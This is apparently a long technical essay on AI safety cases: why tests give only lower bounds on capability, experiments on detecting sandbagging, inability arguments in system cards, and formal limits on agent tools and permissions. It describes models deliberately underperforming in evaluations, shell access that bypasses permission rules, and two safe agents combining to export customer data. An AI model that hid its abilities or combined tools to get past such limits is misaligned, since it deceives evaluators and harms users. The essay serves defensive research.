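In older fields, engineers can often use a system's design to show what it won't do. For example, they build an aircraft's control system to a specification, and can support their claims about it with design checks and formal proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers have no such specification. They train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do.

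### The case that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests can't establish any upper bound on ability. Their main premise is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance.

One example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. As an upper bound on the model's ability, the first result would have been too low by a factor of at least 14.

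Testing the component skills of a dangerous task doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, because a model that narrowly fails at every component might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Testers also have to know which abilities to look for. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological threats that no human expert has considered, in which case nobody would have written a test for them.

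An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, argued that developers should state the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them as part of a safety case. For an upper bound, developers would have to assume, among other things, that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real ones and that the elicitation came close to the best possible. An envelope could have a field for such assumptions, and software could reject a file that left it empty. Human reviewers would still have to judge whether the justifications were sound.

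The buffer-overflow example refutes the claim that GPT-4 Turbo can't exploit most of these flaws, but it is still true that GPT-4 Turbo exploits 5% of them with the original scaffold.

### Claims bounded by effort

That still allows claims of the form "not with this much elicitation", which Barnett and Thiergart partly accept. They say that for the misuse of an existing model, testers only have to be better than the attackers at finding what the model could do, and don't have to find everything.

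Testers can have advantages over people who would misuse a model. They may get a version without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it on the dangerous task. But an attacker who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) can do the same, so an upper bound that relies on these advantages also depends on the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state. They don't make the same claim about a model that acts against its developers' wishes, because it might use its abilities better than any tester could. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm.

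AI companies rely on bounded claims. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how developers try to show that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold. The easiest way is to show that it scores consistently lower than a model already judged safe enough to release. This can work for a small model but not for the most capable one, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

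Developers of stronger models can look for a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills that a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and test whether the model removes it. The conclusion then depends on the experts having chosen the right bottleneck. Developers can instead simulate a large part of the threat, with and without the model, which avoids that assumption but costs far more. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was close to such a simulation, but even that trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

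It would be a mistake to treat a bounded claim as purely statistical, because the testers are themselves a small sample.

Suppose five teams of similar experts each spend 240 hours on elicitation, and none finds a set-up above the threshold. The binomial upper bound on the success rate is then 45%, so nearly half of all such teams might still succeed. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 teams, all of them unsuccessful. An envelope can report what its own testers achieved, but it has to label any extension of that result to other people as an assumption.

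### Experiments on hidden ability

The most awkward assumption is that the model was trying in the test. A model is sandbagging if it deliberately performs below its real ability. To find out whether testers can overcome sandbagging, researchers use models with a known hidden ability that they can restore, which lets them check how much of it a method has recovered.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three honest ones. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which were which. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could not train the models, and 80 more for a second phase, in which it could.

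In the first phase, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. The red team had given the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which didn't affect their accuracy but looked suspicious. In the second phase, the blue team found the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

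| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Missed a sandbagging model and produced many false alarms |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Pointed correctly to one sandbagging model, but odd habits in honest models also set them off |
| Training on one correct demonstration from the same test | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, and sometimes improved honest ones |
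| Training on demonstrations from other tests | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ineffective |

These results make it harder to show that a model is sandbagging, but they are less of a problem for setting an upper bound. If training raises a model's score, the tester should report the higher score, whether the model was hiding its ability or has just learned the task.

But training needs a correct demonstration. The blue team could use up to 16 from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Testers of the world's strongest model have no stronger model to use, and nobody can write a demonstration for a task beyond human ability. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to draw out of their altered models than out of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tests had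 clear right answers, unlike most long tasks.

Other researchers have tried editing a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes two results from 2025. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but that steering, which shifts the internal activity by a fixed amount, failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked. Che and colleagues argued that tampering with a model's weights or activity gives a more cautious estimate of its abilities than prompting does, and called this an upper-bound estimate. It is plausibly an upper bound on what people can get by prompting alone, but it doesn't limit what a more skilful tamperer could get.

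Le and colleagues revisited steering with a different operation. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some layer, and let $v$ be the direction in which honest and sandbagging states differ. Their method replaces the state's position along $v$ with $t^{\star}$, the position it has when the model is honest:

$$h \mapsto h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{\star}v.$$

In one small model, the sandbagging position was −28 and the honest position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way to the honest one, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Moving it to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, which helps explain why smaller shifts had failed.

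On eleven models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on three code models but was unreliable on a general one.

A direction learned from grade-school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous topics, so testers might be able to check for dangerous abilities without hazardous demonstrations. But directions didn't carry over between models that had come to sandbag in different ways, and the method failed on models whose altered processing disrupted the internal state again at every step. The method also requires examples of the same model being honest. Le and colleagues had these because they knew what made each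 model perform fully, but a tester may not know that about an unfamiliar model.

### The inability argument

Developers have used upper bounds mainly to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches this inability argument. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows that it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. To show this, the developer divides the claim into red lines, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and presents evidence that the system crosses none of them.

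The sketch also includes a safety margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, and for further training with about a tenth of the original training compute. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The margin makes the bound more realistic, but someone still has to predict the gains, and few people would have predicted GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%.

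The argument works best when a model does badly on easy versions of the dangerous task, but by February 2026 some leading models no longer did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this ability out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic wrote, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, which therefore "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the higher level of autonomy. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model also saturated the company's cybersecurity tests.

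Once a test is saturated, it no longer provides evidence about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, relying mainly on impressions of its work on long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future scaffolding, but some thought it could with a sufficiently powerful scaffold. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had already more than doubled the standard scaffold's performance.

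METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's finding about the model's ability, and therefore about its risk, rested primarily on this survey of sixteen employees. People who use a model every day may well know more about its abilities than a benchmark can measure. But these employees work for the company that wants to release the model, and their impressions are hard for an outsider to check.

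METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound, but did not get one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

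When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its own tests played a supporting role. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These are reasonable expert judgements, but no program could derive them from a set of test results.

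Anthropic has meanwhile made its case for safety depend less on what its models can't do. In the Opus 4.6 card, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it wouldn't have to rely on such subjective assessments of ability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misaligned models. The first is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the others concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would prevent harm. The first limitation the report lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

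### Biology in November 2026

Anthropic still makes an inability claim about biology. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model would replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. In June, the company wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that the model fell short of this threshold, but that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, noted that this finding depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations.

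The pattern continued with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

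No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance, and asks what number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, the claim has no $\theta$, so software can't check it. The exercise is also weaker evidence for an upper bound because the teams reported significant operational problems, some due to the product and its tools rather than the model. Those problems may have lowered the scores, and a team with better tools might do better with the same model.

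The claim must also specify which product it covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A limit that holds for Fable may therefore not hold for Mythos.

### The strongest claim for the coding agent

The coding agent is an easier case. Its dangerous task involves published flaws, for which working attacks often exist, so testers can train it on correct demonstrations. A program can also check whether an attack worked. Suppose that four security experts spend 240 person-hours looking for the best set-up on a group of practice flaws. If every set-up fails, they can rank them by partial progress, such as making the target program crash. They then run the strongest one on 300 fresh flaws, and it never succeeds. The new entry might read:

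```yaml
- task_class: published-flaws-v1
  direction: at_most
  threshold: 0.01
  confidence: 0.95
  budget: {minutes: 240, attempts: 1}
  conditions:
    scaffolds: [repo-agent-2.4, exploit-agent-1.2]
    tools: [editor, test-runner, debugger]
    further_training: up to 16 correct demonstrations
  elicitation:
    team: 4 security experts
    person_hours: 240
    log: elicit-0077
  evidence: run-0519    # 0 of 300 attacks worked
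  assumptions:
    - attackers cannot copy or retrain the model
    - attackers are no better at elicitation than the team
    - training on demonstrations removes any sandbagging
```

With 95% confidence, the strongest set-up this team found succeeds in at most 1% of four-hour attempts. A program can check the number of failures, the versions and the total logged hours, but not the three assumptions needed to extend this bound to an attacker's set-up.

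The assumptions are not equally well supported. The first is about access, so the developer can support it with evidence about who can reach the weights. The second is reasonable for an amateur but doubtful for a state. The third has some support from the auditing game, but only from two altered models on tests with clear answers, and a four-hour attack is a much longer task. For tasks involving undiscovered flaws, the third assumption would have almost no support, because there are no correct demonstrations to train on. The file should list that task class as untested.

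## Proving limits on tools and permissions

The upper bound on the coding agent's ability rested on three assumptions that no program could check, but the claims about its access need fewer. The agent can affect things only by sending requests to the runtime, the software that carries out its tool calls, and the runtime receives each request before it takes effect. If the runtime refuses every request that is not on a list $D$, then every request it executes is on the list.

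That short proof holds for any model, since the model is just an arbitrary source of requests. A cleverer prompt could invalidate an upper bound on ability, but here it can only change which requests arrive. The hard part is making sure that every action passes through the runtime and that each item on the list permits only what it appears to permit.

### Metere's containment proof

Metere (2026) develops a fuller version of this proof for agent skills in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its manifest declares a set $D$ of capabilities, which are kinds of action such as reading files or connecting to a network.

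A skill can act through the model, which reads the instructions and requests tool calls, or through its scripts, which run as ordinary programs. Metere separates the two because analyzing a script's code can show what the script can do, whereas no comparable analysis exists for a model's weights. The method therefore assumes that the model might request anything.

Each session leaves a trace $\tau$, the sequence of calls the model requested and effects the scripts produced. Let $\Pi(\tau)$ be the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in the trace. The skill has capability containment if, in every session,

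$$\Pi(\tau) \subseteq D.$$

A manifest may declare more than the skill uses, but never less. Metere combines three methods to prove this.

1. Static analysis covers the scripts. A program reads each script without running it and works out a set of effects that includes everything the script could do. Opening a file for writing counts as a file write, and fetching a web page counts as network access. If a script builds new code and runs it, the analysis assumes that it could do anything. The same goes for a script that starts another program, unless the analysis has covered that program too. The result may include effects that never happen, but it can't omit one that could.

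2. Typed tool calls cover the model. In programming, a function's type specifies which inputs it accepts. Metere restricts the function that passes calls on to the tools, so that it accepts a call $e$ only if $\text{cap}(e) \in D$, where $\text{cap}(e)$ is the capability the call uses. A type checker confirms that the runtime respects this restriction. Somebody also has to establish, by inspection or a separate analysis, that no other route leads to the tools.

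3. Bounded model checking covers the log. A solver searches every possible session up to a fixed length for one in which something changes without a matching approved call in the log. Metere suggests a limit of about 100 calls. For longer sessions, the runtime makes the same comparison at regular points while the agent works.

The first method keeps the scripts' effects within $D$, and the second does the same for the model's calls. The composition theorem then implies that everything that takes effect is within $D$.

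Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares network access and file reading, but the static analysis finds that the script also saves the page to a cache. The operator has to declare the write in the manifest or change the script. Scripts often come to do things their manifests don't declare, and a human reviewer can easily miss it.

The skill ships with the results as a bundle of evidence files and a signature. When the runtime starts, it repeats all three analyses and compares the results with those in the bundle. If they match, the runtime no longer requires a person to approve irreversible calls that the manifest permits. If they differ, it moves the skill to a lower level of trust.

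Metere names three things the theorem does not cover. A model can reveal a secret in an ordinary message to the user, without calling a tool. The world can change between when a call is approved and when it runs, for example if someone deletes the file. And an attacker can pressure or trick a person into approving a call. The theorem also assumes that the runtime has no bugs.

The proof is also slightly narrower than the definition. It covers only calls that reach a tool, but a trace includes refused calls too, so an agent that was refused undeclared network access would still violate containment as defined. An envelope should claim only that no undeclared call takes effect, which is the more useful property anyway.

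There is a larger gap between the theory and the published software, which searches scripts for text patterns instead of running a full static analysis. This can miss a function whose name the script assembles while running, so the first method's guarantee no longer holds. The software also replaces the solver with a program that tries every sequence of calls. This is feasible for ten declared capabilities and sessions of eight calls, which give about 214 million sequences, but three capabilities and 100 calls give about $10^{60}$, too many to try.

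### The coding agent's manifest

Checking the coding agent's tool calls can prove part of each access claim in its file.

| Line in the file | What a check on tool calls can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `read: shop-repo` | The editor opens nothing outside the repository | What the agent's own programs open |
| `write: shop-repo/agent-branch` | No tool call writes to another branch | What the code does after a person merges it |
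| `execute: sandbox-7` | Every program starts inside the sandbox | What a program does there |
| `network: none` | The agent has no networking tool | Whether a program in the sandbox can connect |
| `anything_else: denied` | The runtime refuses unlisted calls | Actions that bypass the runtime |

The second line shows that the list must be specific. Metere's definition of containment compares only kinds of capability, so an agent permitted to write files would satisfy the definition even if it wrote to the main branch. For the coding agent, each item in $D$ must pair an action with a resource.

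The third and fourth lines are harder because the agent writes code and runs it. Static analysis can't examine code that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to assume that the test runner can do anything. Metere accepts this and says skills for running code shouldn't aim for the highest level of verification. The sandbox has to enforce the limit instead. If the operating system refuses every network connection from inside the sandbox, the limit on network access holds whatever code the agent writes.

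### When a short list permits almost everything

Permission to use a shell, a program that runs typed commands, can make the rest of a list of permitted tools nearly irrelevant. In the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the entry "Bash", the name of a common shell, matches every shell command. A list that reads "Read, Grep, Bash" therefore lets the agent start almost any program that the user could.

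Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that rules about tool calls don't constrain a process once it is running, and they describe patterns that block certain commands as guardrails against accidents, not as security. For example, a rule might stop an agent's file reader from opening a folder of login keys, but a script the agent starts from the shell could still open it.

According to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks its permission rules inside its own process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and any processes they start. The sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file reader, so keeping the agent out of a folder requires both permission rules and the sandbox.

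An administrator can also configure a sandbox that never runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for instance because a component is missing, by default it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A separate setting makes this a hard failure. Without that setting, "network: none" could be true on one computer and false on another with an identical configuration file. A program that checks the claim therefore needs evidence that the sandbox is active, preferably a failed connection attempt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a September 2026 case in which a research model gained limited, unintended internet access.

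Published skills show how unreliable declarations can be when nothing enforces them. The format for agent skills has an optional field called "allowed-tools", which the specification labels experimental (Willison, 2025). The field lists tools that an agent may use without asking first. Despite its name, in at least one major agent the other tools remain available.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared these declarations with the contents of 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. Half the skills showed evidence that they could run shell commands. Of the 6,061 whose headers a program could read, only 770 declared any tools, and those declarations were often wrong:

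| Declaration compared with the skill's contents | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Only leaves out things the skill can do | 300 | 39% |
| Only lists things the skill doesn't need | 147 | 19% |
| Both errors | 157 | 20% |

Altogether, 59% of the skills left something out of their declarations. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found that developers usually ask for too much instead. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to request many, but a skill can use a shell whether or not its author mentions one. The format also gives authors no way to declare access to passwords and other credentials in a form that software could check against the skill's contents. The scanner found 397 skills that could both read credentials and send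 data over a network.

These figures are estimates from a scanner built by Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work. The scanner uses a language model to infer what a skill can do, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Test runs give the estimates some support. Among skills that declared tools, 91 used at least one capability that the researchers could compare with the declaration, and 54 of these used an undeclared one. The runs also show why observation can't replace enforcement, since only about one skill in twelve used a shell during its test session.

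*SkillScope* (2026) examines whether skills do more than their tasks require, and confirms such excess in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. A more detailed manifest could help. *SkillGuard* (2026) gives every permission one of three effects (allow, confirm or deny) and can add constraints such as "only within the workspace". Its handwritten reference manifests for a set of safe skills average 7.4 permissions per skill. A person can review a list that short, provided that no entry allows an unrestricted shell.

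### Why a declared type is not a contract

Even if the runtime intercepts every call perfectly, it needs an accurate description of what each call does. In Metere's method, $\text{cap}(e)$ provides this by assigning a capability to a call. If a tool labelled "read" also deletes files, the call passes the type check and the deletion goes ahead.

Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, argues that current tool interfaces give little basis for trusting such labels. The document is an Internet-Draft deliberately limited to stating the problem. Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which agents call tools. Every MCP tool has a machine-readable description, or schema, of the inputs it accepts, and may have another for its outputs.

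For Pelov, a schema is only a declaration. A contract would add a stable identity for the interface, a defined relationship between declared and observed behaviour, and consequences when they diverge. MCP falls short of that in four ways:

- A tool may accept any object as input and describe its purpose only in prose. Nothing distinguishes it from a tool whose schemas cover every case, so a program has to assume the worst about both.
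- The party that writes the schema also runs the tool. Clients are advised to check results against the schema, but no third party confirms that the tool behaves as declared.
- The list of tools can change during a session, and declarations carry no version number or fingerprint. The interface that somebody approved may not be the one the agent calls.
- Error messages are free text meant for a language model. A program can't tell from them whether a failed call is safe to repeat or has already changed something.

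A type may guarantee little about what a tool call does, as the coding agent's test runner shows. Suppose its schema requires one input, a string called "command". A command that runs the tests and a command that deletes the repository would both have the correct type. A safer interface would accept only the name of an existing test. The agent could then no longer submit arbitrary commands, but a test is itself a program, possibly one the agent has just written, so it might still be able to delete the repository.

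Pelov proposes separating "bounded" capabilities, whose inputs, outputs and errors a program can check completely, from open-ended ones such as answering questions in ordinary language. Many tools could be bounded because they wrap databases or web services whose interfaces are already fully typed. The label would describe only the interface, however. A correctly typed database query can return text that contains malicious instructions, and the effects of a correctly typed payment depend on the bank. Pelov reports building a prototype from existing components, which suggests the idea is practical, but the draft gives no test results.

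### Two safe agents, one forbidden outcome

Proving each agent's limits does not prove the limits of the whole system, even if every call is intercepted and correctly labelled. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows why with a small mathematical model.

Let $V$ be a set of capabilities, which here can include outcomes such as "customer data has left the company". A rule $S \to T$ means that anyone who has all the capabilities in $S$ can obtain those in $T$. To find everything that a starting set $A$ makes possible, begin with $C_0 = A$ and apply every rule whose preconditions are all present:

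$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{\,T : (S \to T) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\,\}.$$

Repeating this step until nothing new appears gives the closure, $\text{cl}(A)$. $A$ is safe when $\text{cl}(A)$ contains nothing in $F$, the set of forbidden capabilities.

Now take two agents. One can read customer records ($r$), and the other can send email outside the company ($s$). The forbidden outcome $f$ is that customer records leave the company, and the only rule is $\{r, s\} \to \{f\}$. Then

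$$\text{cl}(\{r\}) = \{r\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{s\}) = \{s\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{r,s\}) = \{r,s,f\}.$$

Two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together, because combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. This can happen only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any forbidden outcome could be traced back to a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability would have been unsafe alone.

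Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security engineers have long studied how privileges combine. The result is still a useful warning for anyone assembling a system's envelope from the envelopes of its parts. It also undermines Metere's claim that the method eliminates attacks in which two skills cooperate to get data out. Metere is right that neither skill gains the other's permissions, but a model can read a record with one skill and send it out with the other while both stay within their manifests.

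Experiments suggest that agents combine skills in harmful ways. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, paired skills that only find information with skills that act on it, and counted harm only if something changed in a simulated environment. The rate of harmful results was near zero when the agent used one skill alone and 33.6% when it used both. In another test, adding advisory notes from another skill raised an agent's approval rate for risky requests from 15.7% to 27.0%, although the notes gave no permission. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that authorise each call separately, since a sequence of approved calls can achieve more than any one policy was meant to allow.

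### Listing the forbidden combinations

Given the rules, a computer can calculate a closure quickly. An operator can also list in advance the minimal forbidden combinations, which are unsafe sets of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. A new group of agents is then safe exactly when its pooled capabilities include none of these combinations.

A program can check whether a combination belongs on the list by calculating its closure, then recalculating it with each member left out in turn. This is easy because it takes only one more closure than the combination has members, although Spera classes the problem as coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general. The main obstacle is the length of the list. If a forbidden outcome has ten preconditions, and each has its own set of three tools that can supply it, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ minimal combinations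 of tools.

Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the model to a telephone company's customer service. The example has twelve capabilities and six rules, and it forbids changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. Three of the rules matter here:

| If the agents can | then they can also |
|---|---|
| classify a customer's request | read billing history and search the service catalogue |
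| classify a request and look up the customer | read payment history |
| read billing history and read payment history | export account data in bulk |

An agent that can only read billing history is safe, and so is one that can only read payment history. Together they satisfy the third rule and can export the data. A gate that checked the pair against a list of forbidden combinations would stop the second agent from joining.

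Spera's own version of the example wrongly describes its three agents, for billing, service and payments, as each safe alone. All three can classify requests and look up customers, so by the first two rules each can read both billing and payment history, and by the third each can export the data without help. Spera lists two minimal forbidden combinations, but the rules imply five. A gate that used the shorter list would admit an agent that can already reach the forbidden outcome.

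Running the closure procedure on the published rules exposes this error, which is a reason to automate the check. A missing rule is a worse problem, because the procedure can't reveal it. Spera suggests learning rules from logs of past sessions. Spera found steps that require several others jointly in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. The figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often they lead to harm. Spera concedes that rare combinations are the most likely to be dangerous and may require targeted tests. Spera also leaves open how much data reliable learning would take.

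A fixed list may also never be complete. Xie and colleagues argue that the connections between skills depend on the task and on what has already happened in the session. For example, the output of a skill that lists file names may be harmless in one task but determine which files another skill deletes in the next. A rule broad enough to cover every such case would also block a great deal of ordinary work.

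The rules also depend on assumptions about ability. "Billing history and payment history give bulk export" is a claim about what somebody could do with those two permissions. For the coding agent, a similar rule might be that source code and a debugger together give a working attack. Whether that rule belongs on the list depends on the agent's skill, and leaving it out amounts to claiming that the agent can't build such an attack, which is an upper bound on its ability. The proof that the agent calls only its listed tools remains valid, but it doesn't cover everything the agent could achieve with them.

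An operator can avoid some of these judgements by restricting where data may go. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) aims for guarantees about data flows and when an agent may call each tool. In the example of the two agents, such a policy could block outgoing email from any session that had accessed customer records, without anyone having to predict the email's contents. It would also block legitimate replies to customers. The paper's approach trades some autonomy and usefulness for stronger assurance.

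## Tying the statement to the system that is running

The coding agent's file identifies its model by the hash 9f2c and its scaffold by the hash 41be, and every claim in the file is about that software. A customer who uses the agent over the internet sends requests to an address and gets text back, so they can't see which model or scaffold is running. If the service runs a different model, the file can be true of the software it identifies without describing the system the customer is using.

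A provider may switch models to save money or just to cope with heavy demand. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B but serves the cheaper Llama-3.1-70B, or a quantized version, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. A provider could also skip layers, shorten the context, reduce the reasoning budget or reuse cached answers to similar requests (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). With a weaker substitute, the main risk is that the system falls below the envelope's lower bounds. A stronger substitute, or the same model after further training, may exceed the upper bounds.

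There are five main ways to connect a statement to a running system:

| Method | What goes in | What the verifier learns | Cost | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | A file and the signer's key | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Microseconds for a short file | That the service runs what the file describes |
| Certificate | Model name, tool list and permissions | That the current tool list is the approved one | About 0.1 ms | That the named model wrote the answer |
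| Replay | Recorded requests and a trusted copy of the model | How often the answers match | One extra run per check | What happened on other requests |
| Hardware attestation | Code and weights, as the machine loads them | Which software a protected machine loaded | Under 1% in one prototype | That the hardware is sound |
| Proof of computation | A commitment to the weights, a request and an answer | That the committed model gives this answer | Often dozens of times the computation itself | Anything outside the model, such as tool results |

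### Hashes and signatures

With a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files that have the same hash, so a customer who has downloaded a model can hash the weights and compare the result with the hash in the envelope. A customer of a hosted service doesn't have the weights and has to rely on the provider's claim about which model is running. A signature proves only who made that claim.

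Signed descriptions of tools have the same limitation. *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps agents choose from a large catalogue of tools. Publishers might exaggerate what their tools do, so the company running the system has its own language model rewrite each description, then signs the result. Signing the descriptions for 22 servers with a total of 374 tools took less than 50 milliseconds. But Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge that a signed description doesn't establish that the tool itself is harmless.

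### A certificate for the model and its tools

Zhou's certificate, which stops working when an agent's tool list changes, contains:

- identifiers for the agent and for whoever authorised it, and the agent's public key;
- the model's provider, name and version;
- an identifier, version, hash and set of permissions for each tool;
- limits on which credentials the agent may use, how far it may delegate, which models it may use and how often it may act;
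- a commitment about how closely a repeated run should match the original;
- start and end dates, and the issuer's signature.

Suppose the coding agent asks for the password to a repository. The verifier follows the signatures back to a trusted issuer and checks that no agent along the way has passed on more authority than it had. It then hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certified hash:

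$$H(t) = H^{\text{cert}}.$$

If they differ, it refuses access. Otherwise, it checks that this password is within the agent's limits and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

On a laptop, hashing 100 tools took 52 microseconds and verifying the certificates took about 97. A more private version, which lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid while revealing only some of the contents, takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify. These delays are negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. In a test with five agents and real model calls, all of Zhou's checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a 60-second run.

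The certificate is much stronger evidence about tools than about the model. For an open-source tool, the hash covers the source code, so any change to the code invalidates the certificate. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public name, version and interface. The certificate also identifies the model only by name. In one of Zhou's tests, an agent certified for Claude Sonnet 4 used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The software detected the mismatch only because it received the model's real name, so a provider that labelled Haiku as Sonnet would pass the check.

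### Replaying requests

To catch a false label, a verifier can rerun recorded requests on a trusted copy of the declared model and compare the answers. In Zhou's system, the sender and receiver both sign a record of each exchange, including a hash of the input, so a dishonest agent can't later invent a different input to explain its output.

Replay works only if the same model gives nearly the same answer twice. According to Zhou, *DiFR* (2025) found that regenerated answers match in more than 98% of tokens when the sampling settings are fixed. Zhou's own study of hosted services found much more variation. It covered nine models from seven providers, with 100 prompts, ten repetitions of each and the randomness setting at zero. That design implies 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400, so the study may have been smaller than described. The main measure was the share of character positions at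 which two answers agree:

| Model | Average match between repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

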